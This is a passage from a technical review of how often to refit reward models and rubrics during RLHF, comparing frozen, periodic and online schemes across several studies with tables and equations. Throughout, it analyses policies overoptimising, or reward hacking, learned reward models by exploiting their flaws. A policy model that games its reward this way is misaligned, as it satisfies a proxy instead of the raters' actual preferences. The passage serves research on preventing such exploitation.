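2. A new reward model trained on the comparisons, always from the same initial parameters.
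3. The policy trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The reward model trained for only about 160 gradient steps per round, making five passes over 1,000 comparisons in batches of 32. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of the one Bai and colleagues used, so the penalty did little to constrain the policy. Wolf and colleagues measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

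The first experiments compared ways of combining data from different rounds. The policy returned to its initial parameters at the start of each round, so every final policy had the same amount of training and differed only in the reward model it was trained against. The first round also serves as the frozen reward model case.

| Data for the reward model | Comparisons | Source of the answers | Gold score of the policy |
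|---|---|---|---|
| First round (frozen) | 1,000 | Starting policy | Falls below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Third-round policy | Stays positive |
| Sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Starting policy and three later ones | Stays positive, slightly better than latest only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Starting policy and three later ones | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 |

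The frozen and latest-only reward models were trained on the same number of comparisons, but only the frozen one led to a collapse. Newer answers therefore prevented the collapse even without a larger training set. The sampled and pooled datasets contained the same mixture of rounds, and the pooled one did better because it was four times as large.

Pooling could help by giving the newest batch less weight, which stabilised the reward model and policy in the previous section's model of full refits, or by providing more labels. The newest round makes up a quarter of both the pooled and the sampled data, yet sampling was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. The advantage of pooling in these experiments therefore seems to come mostly from the additional labels. There was no sign that old comparisons made the reward model less accurate for the current policy, as they can when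 a reward model is badly misspecified.

The same model predicted growing oscillations when a policy trains to convergence between full refits on fresh data, but Wolf and colleagues' latest-only runs improved from the first round to the fourth. The policy may not have converged in 6,000 steps, or it may be that even a small reward model could represent most of the gold model's preferences, leaving less for each refit to correct. Three refits are also too few to rule out a slow oscillation.

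When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or parameters of successive models, which amounts to a partial refit, was not significantly better than using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores worked much better, as did training the policy on the lowest score from any model. By the fourth round, both methods did nearly as well as pooling.

For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. By then, refitting had narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores, but some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, after rescaling each to the same mean and variance. Within a round, the distributions became more alike as the policy's answers approached those in the reward model's data. They diverged again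 as the policy moved further away, fastest in the first round.

A reward model can therefore lose accuracy on policies either earlier or later in training than those that produced its data. If it is trained only on the latest data, a policy restarted from its original parameters first goes through a stage of training that the data doesn't cover. This may explain why sampling from all rounds works slightly better.

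The frozen reward model used 1,000 labels, while the four rounds used 4,000 in total, even when later reward models were trained without the earlier labels. The study did not test a frozen reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, which would have shown whether it is better to collect a fixed number of labels all at once or over several rounds. Bai and colleagues' controlled experiment did fix the number of comparisons, so its result is a useful complement.

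### Restarting the policy between rounds

Wolf and colleagues then let the policy continue from its latest parameters instead of restarting, which performed worst of all their methods. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved in every round when data was sampled the same way. Refitting could therefore improve the reward model without repairing the policy.

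They attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's answers became less varied over prolonged training. Policy gradient methods can reinforce only answers the policy produces. If nearly all of its answers exploit the same flaw, a corrected reward model gives them low scores but has few better answers to reward.

In the exploitation model from the section on singular perturbation, exploitation declines as soon as the penalty is high enough, however large the exploitation has grown. A real policy might not recover from the first large swing, even where the model's oscillations die away. For such a policy, the size of the largest overshoot matters as well as stability near the resting point.

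A compromise is to start each round between the previous round's initial and final parameters:

$$\theta_{k}^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Setting $\eta=1$ continues from the latest policy, and $\eta=0$ always restarts. Intermediate values produced steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover. No method did better than restarting with pooled data.

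However, restarting discards the previous round's policy training, so the policy can move only as far as one round of training takes it. Restarting also changes the coupled system, because the policy's parameters no longer carry over between rounds. An error can then persist only through the comparisons and reward models that developers keep. Results from schemes with restarts may therefore not apply to online refitting, where both learners continue from their latest parameters.

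### Refitting after every batch

Asghari and colleagues used a policy with 9 billion parameters to compare frozen, periodic and online reward models. They simulated the raters with a separate reward model, which was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This simulator converted the difference between two answers' scores into a probability and sampled its choice accordingly, so its labels were noisy. The experiments used up to 200,000 training prompts, with one choice per prompt. The main measure was the win rate, the average probability that the simulator would prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's on 1,000 other prompts.

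For each batch of 64 prompts, the online scheme had four steps:

1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the simulator chose between two of them picked at random.
2. The reward model took one gradient step on the 64 choices.
3. The policy took one step on the same prompts, using the updated reward model. The training pairs were the two answers that the simulator had compared and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16.
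4. The policy took another step on 64 new prompts, for which the reward model's scores replaced the simulator's choices. The training pairs were the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and the second-highest and second-lowest.

The policy therefore took two steps for every one by the reward model. The paper doesn't give the learning rates, so either could have been the faster learner. Going by step counts alone, it was the policy, which is the opposite of the separation in Borkar's theorem, where the reward model would be the fast learner.

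Several other things changed along with the refit interval:

| | Frozen | Periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fits over 200,000 choices | 1 | About 8 | 3,125 small updates |
| Reward model starts from | Initial parameters | Initial parameters each time | Latest parameters |
| Policy starts from | Starting policy | Starting policy each time | Latest policy |
| Choices used in each fit | All | All so far | Newest 64 |
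| Pairs for policy training | Random | Random | Partly selected by score |

All the schemes with refits did much better than the frozen one. The comparison was fair because Asghari and colleagues saved the frozen scheme's policy every 160 steps and kept the version with the best win rate on separate test prompts. This early stopping protected it from the kind of collapse that Wolf and colleagues observed, so preventing collapse doesn't fully explain the gain from refitting.

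The difference between periodic and online refitting is harder to interpret. An online policy that trains on the best and worst of 16 answers may learn faster than one that trains on random pairs, regardless of the refit interval. Studies that change only the interval are a better test of its effect. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic refitting improves as the interval shrinks, but that training new models so often eventually takes too much compute.

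Their best results came from adding uncertainty-guided exploration to the online scheme. They attached 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each pair gave its own estimate of the reward. For every prompt, the algorithm sent the simulator the two answers whose predicted comparison varied most across these estimates. In a sentiment question, for instance, comparing "positive" with "neutral" is more informative than comparing two wordings of "positive".

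With exploration, the online scheme needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the frozen scheme's win rate at 200,000. This gain of more than tenfold comes from both refitting and better question selection, so the refit schedule accounts for only part of it. The online scheme without exploration is the appropriate baseline for measuring the effect of question selection, since its policy and reward model updates are almost the same.

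Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain at a million choices. They fitted the win rate after $n$ choices with the curve

$$w(n) = 1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each scheme (this $b$ has nothing to do with the reward model's speed). On these curves, the frozen scheme would need a billion choices to match exploration with a million. That is 5,000 times as many as in the experiments, and the result is sensitive to the exponent. If the frozen scheme's $b$ were 10% larger and its win rate at 200,000 choices stayed the same, it would need about 460 million. The measured tenfold gain is much firmer evidence than the projection.

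Using a separate reward model also helped. When Asghari and colleagues instead updated the policy directly from the choices, their best version performed only somewhat better than the frozen scheme and much worse than online refitting.

### The sudden drop and the affirmative nudge

In these experiments, the win rates of earlier online algorithms rose at first but collapsed after a number of batches. Developers can return to a version of the policy saved before the collapse, or they can delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate. Both options gave lower win rates than Asghari and colleagues' remedy, a small change to the policy's update.

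For an answer $Y$ and an alternative $Y'$, let $p$ be the reward model's predicted probability that $Y$ wins. The original update, leaving out the KL penalty, was

$$\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid x)$$

It makes $Y$ more likely if the reward model expects it to win and less likely otherwise. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If $Y$ is the predicted winner and $w=p-\tfrac12$, the two updates add up to

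$$w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid x) - w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y'\mid x)$$

The remedy, an "affirmative nudge", adds a small positive number $\epsilon$ to the signal for every answer, so the winner's weight becomes $w+\epsilon$ and the loser's becomes $-(w-\epsilon)$.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05. If the reward model gives $Y$ a 75% chance of winning, the weights change from 0.25 and $-0.25$ to 0.30 and $-0.20$. If it gives $Y$ only a 52% chance, they change from 0.02 and $-0.02$ to 0.07 and 0.03, so both answers become more likely. The nudge makes the policy suppress losing answers more slowly, or reinforce them when the reward model rates the two answers almost equally.

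Adding a constant to every signal, like using a critic's baseline, leaves the expected update unchanged when a policy samples answers from its own distribution, so it isn't obvious why this should help. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the constant can change the expected update when the answers come from a different distribution.

The online scheme departs from the ideal case in several ways. It selects many of its training pairs by score. It clips the gradients and rescales them with an adaptive optimiser, so two updates with the same average can have different effects. When the policy generates answers for comparison, it samples each token from the five most likely options instead of the full distribution.

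The restriction to five tokens suggests one possible mechanism. Let $\mu$ be the restricted distribution at some point in an answer. If $\mu$ is held fixed while the gradient is calculated, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

A positive constant therefore shifts probability in the full distribution towards the five most likely tokens. Without the constant, suppressing a losing answer can shift probability to tokens outside the five. Those tokens have no effect on sampled answers until one becomes likely enough to enter the top five, so the damage could build up unnoticed and then appear suddenly. Asghari and colleagues don't propose this mechanism or give any other cause for the drop.

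Their KL penalty would not necessarily stop such a drift, because it measures the policy's distance from a moving average of its past parameters rather than from the starting policy. Like a critic's target network, this average lags behind the policy but eventually follows it, so the penalty resists only fast movement.

### A timescale instability or a faulty policy update?

A reward model that corrects the policy's exploitation too slowly could make the pair unstable, as in the exploitation model. Slowing the policy enough should cure this instability, but a small reduction may only postpone it, so the delay seen with a lower learning rate may still fit this explanation. Let the policy's speed be $s$, so that $e'=s(e-4r)$ and $r'=b(e-r)$. The pair is stable when $b>s$. Otherwise, if it oscillates, the oscillations grow at rate $(s-b)/2$.

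| Policy speed $s$ | Reward model speed $b$ | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | $-0.05$ |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.6 makes the oscillations grow a fifth as fast, so a collapse would come much later, and reducing it to 0.4 prevents the collapse. Halving both speeds leaves the update ratio unchanged, so it only delays the collapse. Asghari and colleagues don't say whether they lowered one learning rate or both. The delay they saw is compatible with a timescale instability in either case, but it would not be if the collapse were only delayed however low the policy learning rate was.

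Lowering the learning rate would also delay failure if the policy update were faulty. If each step does damage in proportion to its size, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before the policy fails, but no learning rate would be low enough to prevent the failure.

There is good evidence that updates of this kind can fail even when the reward model is not the cause. Asghari and colleagues' policy update is a variation on a method that Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues developed in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024). The original method gives preferred answers a weight of $\alpha$ and rejected ones a weight of $1-\alpha$, and adds a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks and on a language model with 2 billion parameters.

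Training on rejected examples alone was unstable without a strong enough KL penalty, but $\beta$ made little difference to stability when training used only preferred examples. The language model trained against a fixed reward model, so slow refitting could not have caused this instability. The nudge in the example above corresponds to raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 for a pair with a predicted win probability of 75%.

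The asymmetry comes from the logarithm. Training can raise a good answer's log-probability only to zero, but it can lower a bad answer's without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows how this unlimited decrease can drive a model's outputs to extremes when the training answers come from another policy. Early stopping, a suitable baseline or a KL penalty can reduce the damage, but they partly ignore the bad answers, which limits how much the policy can learn from them. Returning to a saved policy resembles early stopping, and adding a nudge resembles using a baseline.

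Asghari and colleagues use a relative signal. Even when all 16 answers are good, the lowest-scoring one still loses to the highest-scoring one, so there is always an answer to suppress. If training used only the policy's own answers and an absolute standard of quality, suppression would fade as bad answers became rare.

Suppressing bad answers can also affect good ones, because different answers share the same network parameters. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that negative updates in GRPO, a critic-free method, can reduce the probability of correct answers or keep it from rising much.

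The resulting failure can look much like the online drop. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) followed this process in models that use search tools to answer questions. The probability of correct answers barely changed at first, then declined slowly while rewards continued to rise, between about steps 60 and 120 in one run. It then fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

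The nudge's success is inconclusive because the nudge may also reduce exploitation of the reward model. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline by a constant is equivalent to adding a term that makes the policy imitate an older policy's answers. This term could slow the policy's movement and so increase the effective update ratio. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* shows that, in the off-policy setting, imitation can also discourage answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

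Ordinary overoptimisation could also cause a drop. In Abdolmaleki and colleagues' language experiments, the version that used both preferred and rejected answers learned fastest but was also the quickest to exploit the fixed reward model. Its results against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, worsened partway through training. More frequent refits might not always prevent this. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining on exploitative answers can reinforce the errors they exploit.

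A fault in the policy update probably best explains the online drop. It accounts for the delay at lower learning rates and the effect of the nudge, and closely related updates fail even when the reward model is fixed. Researchers could test this explanation by tracking the reward model's scores alongside the win rate. If the scores stay high while the win rate falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model, but if both fall together, the policy is more likely to have broken down. Researchers could also train the reward model for ten steps per batch instead of one, with enough fresh comparisons to avoid overfitting, and leave the policy update unchanged. This should weaken or eliminate a timescale instability, but damage from suppressing losing answers should continue at about the same rate.

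## Experiments that vary the refit interval

Several studies varied the refit interval and kept most of the training set-up the same. In three of them, the shortest interval did worse than a longer one, although Asghari and colleagues report that periodic refitting improves as the interval shrinks. The effect of a shorter interval depends largely on what each refit adds and what it disrupts.

### Refitting on the original labels

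To refit the reward model without new labels, Ackermann and colleagues use the current policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$ to give each original comparison the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

A pair that the current policy would produce twice as often as the starting policy therefore gets twice the weight. The chance that raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ cancels out of the ratio because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers.

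They first tried these weights on a toy problem, where each answer is a point in a square and the reward model has only four hidden units, too few to represent the bumpy true reward. With a frozen reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the reward model every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages.

For language models the raw weights vary far too much, since the ratio for a whole answer multiplies the ratios for all its tokens. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened them to

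$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

This change caps each comparison's weight at 1.002, and a pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to produce still has a weight of about 0.90. The refitted model therefore learns from almost the same mixture of data as the original one.

In the main experiment, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, always choosing the one it scored higher. Standard PPO trained for 300,000 samples against a frozen reward model. The corrected version trained for the same number of samples in three equal stages, with the reward model refitted before the second and third. The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by the gold model, with the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

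| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% ± 4.5 |
| PPO, frozen reward model | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
| Two stages (one refit) | 71.4% ± 2.9 |
| Three stages (two refits) | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Refits on invented labels | 57.1% ± 9.7 |

The last row shows an earlier method that refits on the current policy's answers but generates its own labels. It groups several answers to a prompt by meaning and treats one from the largest group as the winner. On average it scored below the frozen reward model, and its results varied a great deal between seeds. Refitting a reward model on the current policy's answers is of little use if the labels are unreliable.

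Three stages also beat the frozen reward model for larger policies, though each size was run with one seed. The win rate rose from 47.3% to 75.4% for the policy with 2.8 billion parameters and from 64.9% to 79.8% for the one with 6.9 billion. The gains on a chatbot dataset were only about three percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

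It is less clear how much of this comes from the weights, because Ackermann and colleagues also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy after each refit. In a single-seed comparison, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the penalty's reference while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Weakening the KL penalty in standard PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

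Stronger weighting also had no consistent effect. Two-stage win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% for exponents between 0.001 and 0.03, with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, the unlikely pair in the example above would count only 0.05 times. None of the ablations retrains the reward model with equal weights, so part of the remaining gain may come from replacing one reward model with another that makes different mistakes.

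### Longer intervals and a critic that has to relearn

Ackermann and colleagues then varied the interval on the same summarisation task. Refitting every 100,000 samples reached a higher gold score than refitting every 50,000 or 25,000, and it also scored higher at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

They suspect that the cause is the critic, which they reset at every refit along with the optimiser's running averages. The new critic's estimates are poor at first. In three runs with different seeds, its loss was high for roughly the first 20,000 samples of a stage. That is 20% of a 100,000-sample interval but 80% of a 25,000-sample one, so with the shortest interval, PPO would be using unreliable gradients for most of each stage. In practice, they found that training the policy to convergence on each reward model worked well.

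The explanation is plausible, but the sweep is weak evidence for it. The sweep used one seed per interval, and win rates in the main experiment varied by two or three points between seeds. Shorter intervals also update the KL penalty's reference more often, which weakens the limit on how far the policy can move in total. A run that kept the critic, or used a method without one, would have tested the explanation directly.

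Early in training, shorter intervals looked better, so Ackermann and colleagues suggest they may suit developers who can run only a few policy updates. But refits take time. On eight GPUs, policy training on 100,000 samples took 169 minutes and a refit took 52. At an interval of 25,000 samples, each refit would take longer than the 42 minutes of policy training that follow it.

In the exploitation model, training to convergence between refits was unstable when the refits were full, but not when they were small corrections. Ackermann and colleagues' refits are probably small, because the data and labels stay the same and the weights are nearly equal. Their result therefore doesn't show that equally long intervals would be safe with fresh data alone.

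### Reward models that work only for their own policy

A refit interval that works well for the policy being trained can still produce a poor reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the final reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. They call it a relearning failure if the new policy scores badly on the true reward.

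The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is essentially its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons in 50 batches, with labels simulated from the true reward. Total policy training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps between batches of labels. Each setting had ten runs, and five new policies were trained on each of the resulting reward models.

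More training between batches improved the original policy but made its reward model worse at training new policies. McKinney and colleagues found that the clips used in the comparisons covered a wide range of true rewards with 1 million steps between batches, but were concentrated among high rewards with 8 million. The reward model in the 8-million-step case was therefore trained on plenty of good running but little of the progress from bad running to good, which may be why it was worse at training new policies.

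The experiment fixed the number of batches, so longer intervals also meant up to eight times as much total training. The original policy's improvement therefore doesn't show that long intervals are better for it.

The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a corner. There, the new policies improved with more training between batches and then levelled off. The learned reward drifted further from the true one, by a standard measure of distance between reward functions, after 400,000 steps, but the new policies performed no worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in so simple a task the original policy either finds the best route or fails to explore at all, which makes gradual damage unlikely.

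A second grid world showed that these failures can go unnoticed during training. The original policies performed about the same whether the reward was a single network or the average of five. Every new policy did at least as well as the original when the reward was the average, but with a single network some did much better and almost as many did much worse, sometimes earning close to nothing. The single network had assigned spuriously high rewards to places the original policy rarely visited, and a new policy could find them.

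Relearning matters directly for schemes that restart the policy after each refit, because every round then trains a new policy. Most of Wolf and colleagues' schemes restarted the policy in this way.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied the related question of how long a policy can train on a finished reward. Their method starts from a human-written reward and learns a correction from preferences. Each round, it compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, then updates the correction. The method mainly lowers rewards that are too high and is meant to leave the others unchanged.

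The repaired rewards could reliably train new policies with different random seeds. Training for longer than the original method did gave equal or better results in simulations of motorway traffic and pandemic policy, but performance eventually deteriorated in a simulation of insulin dosing. So even with the same method, how long a policy can train on a reward before performance declines depends on the task. The fixed reference policy may have helped the repaired rewards to generalise, because it keeps behaviour from outside the current policy in every batch. The HalfCheetah data increasingly lacked such behaviour.

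Some of the competing methods in the same study oscillated or got worse as they collected more preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the reward causing large changes in the policy's performance. Wolf and colleagues doubt the convergence conditions for repeated retraining because of the same sensitivity.

### Rubrics instead of fitted scores

Two studies from 2026 varied the interval between rubric updates. Unlike a fitted reward model, which scores an answer directly, a rubric consists of written criteria that a separate judge model applies. Updating the rubric changes the judge's instructions but can leave the judge itself frozen.

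Outdated reward models and rubrics also tend to fail differently. An outdated reward model can push the policy towards bad answers, while an outdated rubric may stop being informative because every answer now meets its criteria. Both studies train the policy with versions of GRPO, where a group of answers with identical scores provides no gradient. With an outdated rubric, the policy therefore stops learning rather than moving towards bad answers, so updating a rubric too late may do less damage than refitting a reward model too late.

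*SkillRubric* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that answer questions about images with tools such as web search and a code interpreter. For each type of task, it keeps written guidance for the agent and a matching rubric for the judge, and revises them in turn. New guidance has to improve results with the policy frozen. A new rubric has to agree better with a fixed verdict on whether the agent succeeded, and not just by relaxing its criteria. The table shows average success rates over eight benchmarks for two base models.

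| Policy steps between updates | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.57% | 26.31% |
| 10 | 17.88% | 28.79% |
| 20 | 16.17% | 26.97% |
| Never | 13.58% | 25.49% |

An interval of 10 steps was best for both models, and every interval tested did better than leaving the guidance and rubrics fixed. Jiang and colleagues argue that after only 5 steps the agent is still adapting to the last revision, so its mistakes may be temporary and the next revision responds to the wrong problems. After 20 steps, they argue, new kinds of failure have gone uncorrected for too long. Sampling noise could also make revisions less reliable at the shortest interval, because each step produces 64 attempts and 5 steps yield only 320 from which to judge what needs changing.

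The interval applied to the guidance as well as the rubrics, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reward. When only the rubrics were updated every 10 steps, the success rates were 16.33% and 26.28%. The second model's rate is less than a percentage point above that of the fixed version. Each benchmark result also comes from one attempt per task. The agreement between the two models is reassuring, but both were trained on the same tasks.

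RACE is the reward-triggered switching method from *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. One 8-billion-parameter model serves as both the policy and the rubric generator, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model is the judge. RACE counts a group of answers as saturated if their scores are high and nearly equal. It switches to rubric training when a running average of the share of saturated groups exceeds a threshold, which starts at 40%.

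The main measure was an average over eight benchmarks, such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. All versions had 500 policy updates.

| Schedule | Policy score | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by the state of the rewards | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Fixed 50/50 alternation | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |

RACE also adjusts its thresholds so that policy phases last about 25 steps and rubric phases about 12. Lowering these targets to 10 and 5 steps cut the policy score to 71.4, so more frequent switching did not help in this case either. No benchmark improved, and nearly half of the drop came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH.

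Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. According to the paper, this is because a better policy saturates its rubrics sooner and needs more frequent updates. The controller may also have shortened the phases, since it makes switching easier whenever they run longer than 25 steps. That could explain a return to 25, but probably not a fall below it unless the controller overshot. If the paper's interpretation is right, the best interval shrinks during training, and a fixed schedule that suits the start of a run will be too slow later.

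RACE's rubric updates use no new human judgements. They reward a rubric for separating stored pairs of answers in the order the old rubric gave them, and penalise any reversal. This can restore differences between scores that have become too similar, but it cannot correct pairs that the old rubric ranked wrongly. The result is therefore better evidence about when to sharpen a reward than about when to correct its rankings.

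### Why the findings disagree

Asghari and colleagues used the same interval in all their periodic runs, so their published results don't test their claim about shorter intervals. But there are good reasons to expect the best interval for their scheme to be shorter than for the others.

In their scheme, the policy restarts in every round and trains on all the prompts so far, so the final policy gets the same amount of training whatever the interval. A shorter interval only means that the labels come from more recent policies. In Ackermann and colleagues' scheme, the policy instead continues from where it left off, so halving the interval halves the time it can spend learning from each reward model.

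The experiments also differ in whether each refit uses new labels. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, each refit adds choices between answers from a newer policy, which can reveal mistakes that the old data never covered. Reweighting only changes the emphasis among existing comparisons, so there is less to gain from each refit and the disruption it causes matters more.

Their policy update also has no critic that would have to relearn the values of answers after a refit. Their periodic scheme does need extra computation because of its restarts. With eight equal rounds, policy training totals 4.5 times that of a single full run, and with sixteen rounds it totals 8.5 times. Their online scheme avoids this extra computation because it never restarts either model.

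| Scheme | What a refit learns from | Critic | Policy after a refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | New and old labels | None | Restarts |
| Asghari and colleagues, online | New labels | None | Continues |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Original labels, reweighted | Resets | Continues |
| Jiang and colleagues | New attempts with a fixed verdict | None | Continues |
| *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* | Stored pairs in their old order | None | Continues, sharing parameters with the rubric generator |

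The critic can't fully explain why very short intervals did worse, because they also did worse in the two rubric studies, which don't use a critic. A policy may need time to adapt to a changed reward even when its gradients are accurate. In RACE, rubric training also changes the policy's own parameters, so frequent switching could disturb the policy in a way that refitting a separate reward model would not.

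### What sets the best interval

A rough calculation shows how these costs combine. Suppose that the policy makes no progress for the first $c$ samples after a refit, and that over an interval of $k$ samples the reward model's guidance is on average worth a fraction $1-k/D$ of perfect guidance. The progress per sample is then

$$\left(1-\frac{c}{k}\right)\left(1-\frac{k}{D}\right)$$

which is largest at $k=\sqrt{cD}$. The 20,000 samples during which Ackermann and colleagues' critic was inaccurate give a value for $c$. If $D$ is 500,000, a number chosen here to put the optimum at their best interval, the formula gives:

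| Interval $k$ | Share of training after the critic recovers | Value of the guidance | Progress per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 50,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 200,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Anything that makes a refit more disruptive, such as resetting the critic or a large jump in the scores, raises $c$ and lengthens the best interval. The interval grows with the square root of $c$, so a fourfold increase in $c$ doubles it. Smaller refits, recentred scores or a period of training the critic alone would reduce $c$. If $c$ falls to zero, the best interval under the formula is the shortest possible, as Asghari and colleagues' claim would suggest.

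Anything that makes the reward model go out of date sooner lowers $D$ and shortens the interval. Examples are a high policy learning rate, a weak KL penalty, narrow preference data and a reward model too simple for the raters' preferences. A rubric that the policy quickly satisfies has the same effect.

Computing time and slow labelling are also reasons to use longer intervals. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs, one refit took about as much time as training the policy on 31,000 samples. Maximising progress per minute instead of per sample would move the optimum in the table to about 133,000. When labels arrive slowly, a short interval leaves few new comparisons for each refit, and a model trained on those alone would be noisy. Pooling old and new comparisons or taking small steps reduces this problem.

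The formula accounts for an old reward model being less useful, but not for instability. The refit interval must therefore still stay within the stability limit of the coupled reward model and policy, however large $c$ is. The HalfCheetah results suggest that a developer who wants to reuse the reward model on other policies has another reason to refit often, or at least to keep collecting comparisons of weaker answers.

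An interval that worked in one system is unlikely to transfer to another. Ten steps in SkillRubric produce 640 attempts, and 25 steps in RACE produce 12,800 answers, while Ackermann and colleagues' best interval was 100,000. A trigger based on the state of training may transfer better, but it has to detect the particular way the reward fails. RACE's trigger fires when scores are high and nearly equal, so it could miss a policy that is exploiting a fitted reward model while scores still vary. For that case, developers could refit after the policy has moved a set distance, or when the reward model's scores start to differ from raters' judgments on a small sample of new answers.

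## Updating the reward model throughout policy training: gains and collapses

Few developers can afford new human labels at every policy step, so several methods update the reward model continually from cheaper signals, such as automatic answer checks or the reward model's own scores. The reward model can then adapt as the policy changes, but this improves training only if the signal contains information about response quality.

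### Collapse with correct labels

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained models on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. The program checks only finished solutions, so they also trained a reward model to score partial ones. In training, every prefix of a correct solution (the text up to some token) counts as a success, and every prefix of a wrong solution counts as a failure. The reward model is itself a language model $\pi_\phi$, and its score for the first $t$ tokens is

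$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}$$

where $s_i$ is the text before token $y_i$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if the reward model finds the tokens more likely, on average, than the reference model does.

The value this reward model converges to depends on the policy, as a critic's does, because a partial solution has a higher value when the policy is better at finishing it. In each iteration, the policy therefore generates four solutions per problem, the program checks them, and both models train on the results. The learning rate is $10^{-4}$ for the reward model and $3\times10^{-5}$ for the policy.

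These labels are correct but unbalanced, since most solutions to an easy problem are right and most solutions to a hard one are wrong. A reward model can reduce its loss on such data by learning which problems are easy, which doesn't help it compare solutions to the same problem. Gao, Chen and colleagues balance the updates in three steps:

1. For each problem $x$, they calculate the share $\mu(x)$ of its solutions that are correct.
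2. They give each correct solution the weight $1-\mu(x)$ and each wrong one the weight $\mu(x)$.
3. They add $V(x)=\log\frac{\mu(x)}{1-\mu(x)}$ to the reward model's scores inside the loss.

With $w$ as the weight and $m=5$ as a margin between good and bad scores, the loss for each prefix is

$$-w\log\sigma\big(\bar v - m + V\big)\ \text{if correct}, \qquad -w\log\big[1-\sigma\big(\bar v + m + V\big)\big]\ \text{if wrong}$$

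where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose three of the four solutions are correct. Each has a weight of 0.25, so together they count as much as the wrong one, whose weight is 0.75. The shift $V$ is about 1.1. Without it, the loss pushes correct solutions above 5 and wrong ones below $-5$. With it, these boundaries become 3.9 and $-6.1$, so the common outcome loses influence sooner and the rare one keeps it for longer. On a hard problem with one correct solution in four, the boundaries are 6.1 and $-3.9$.

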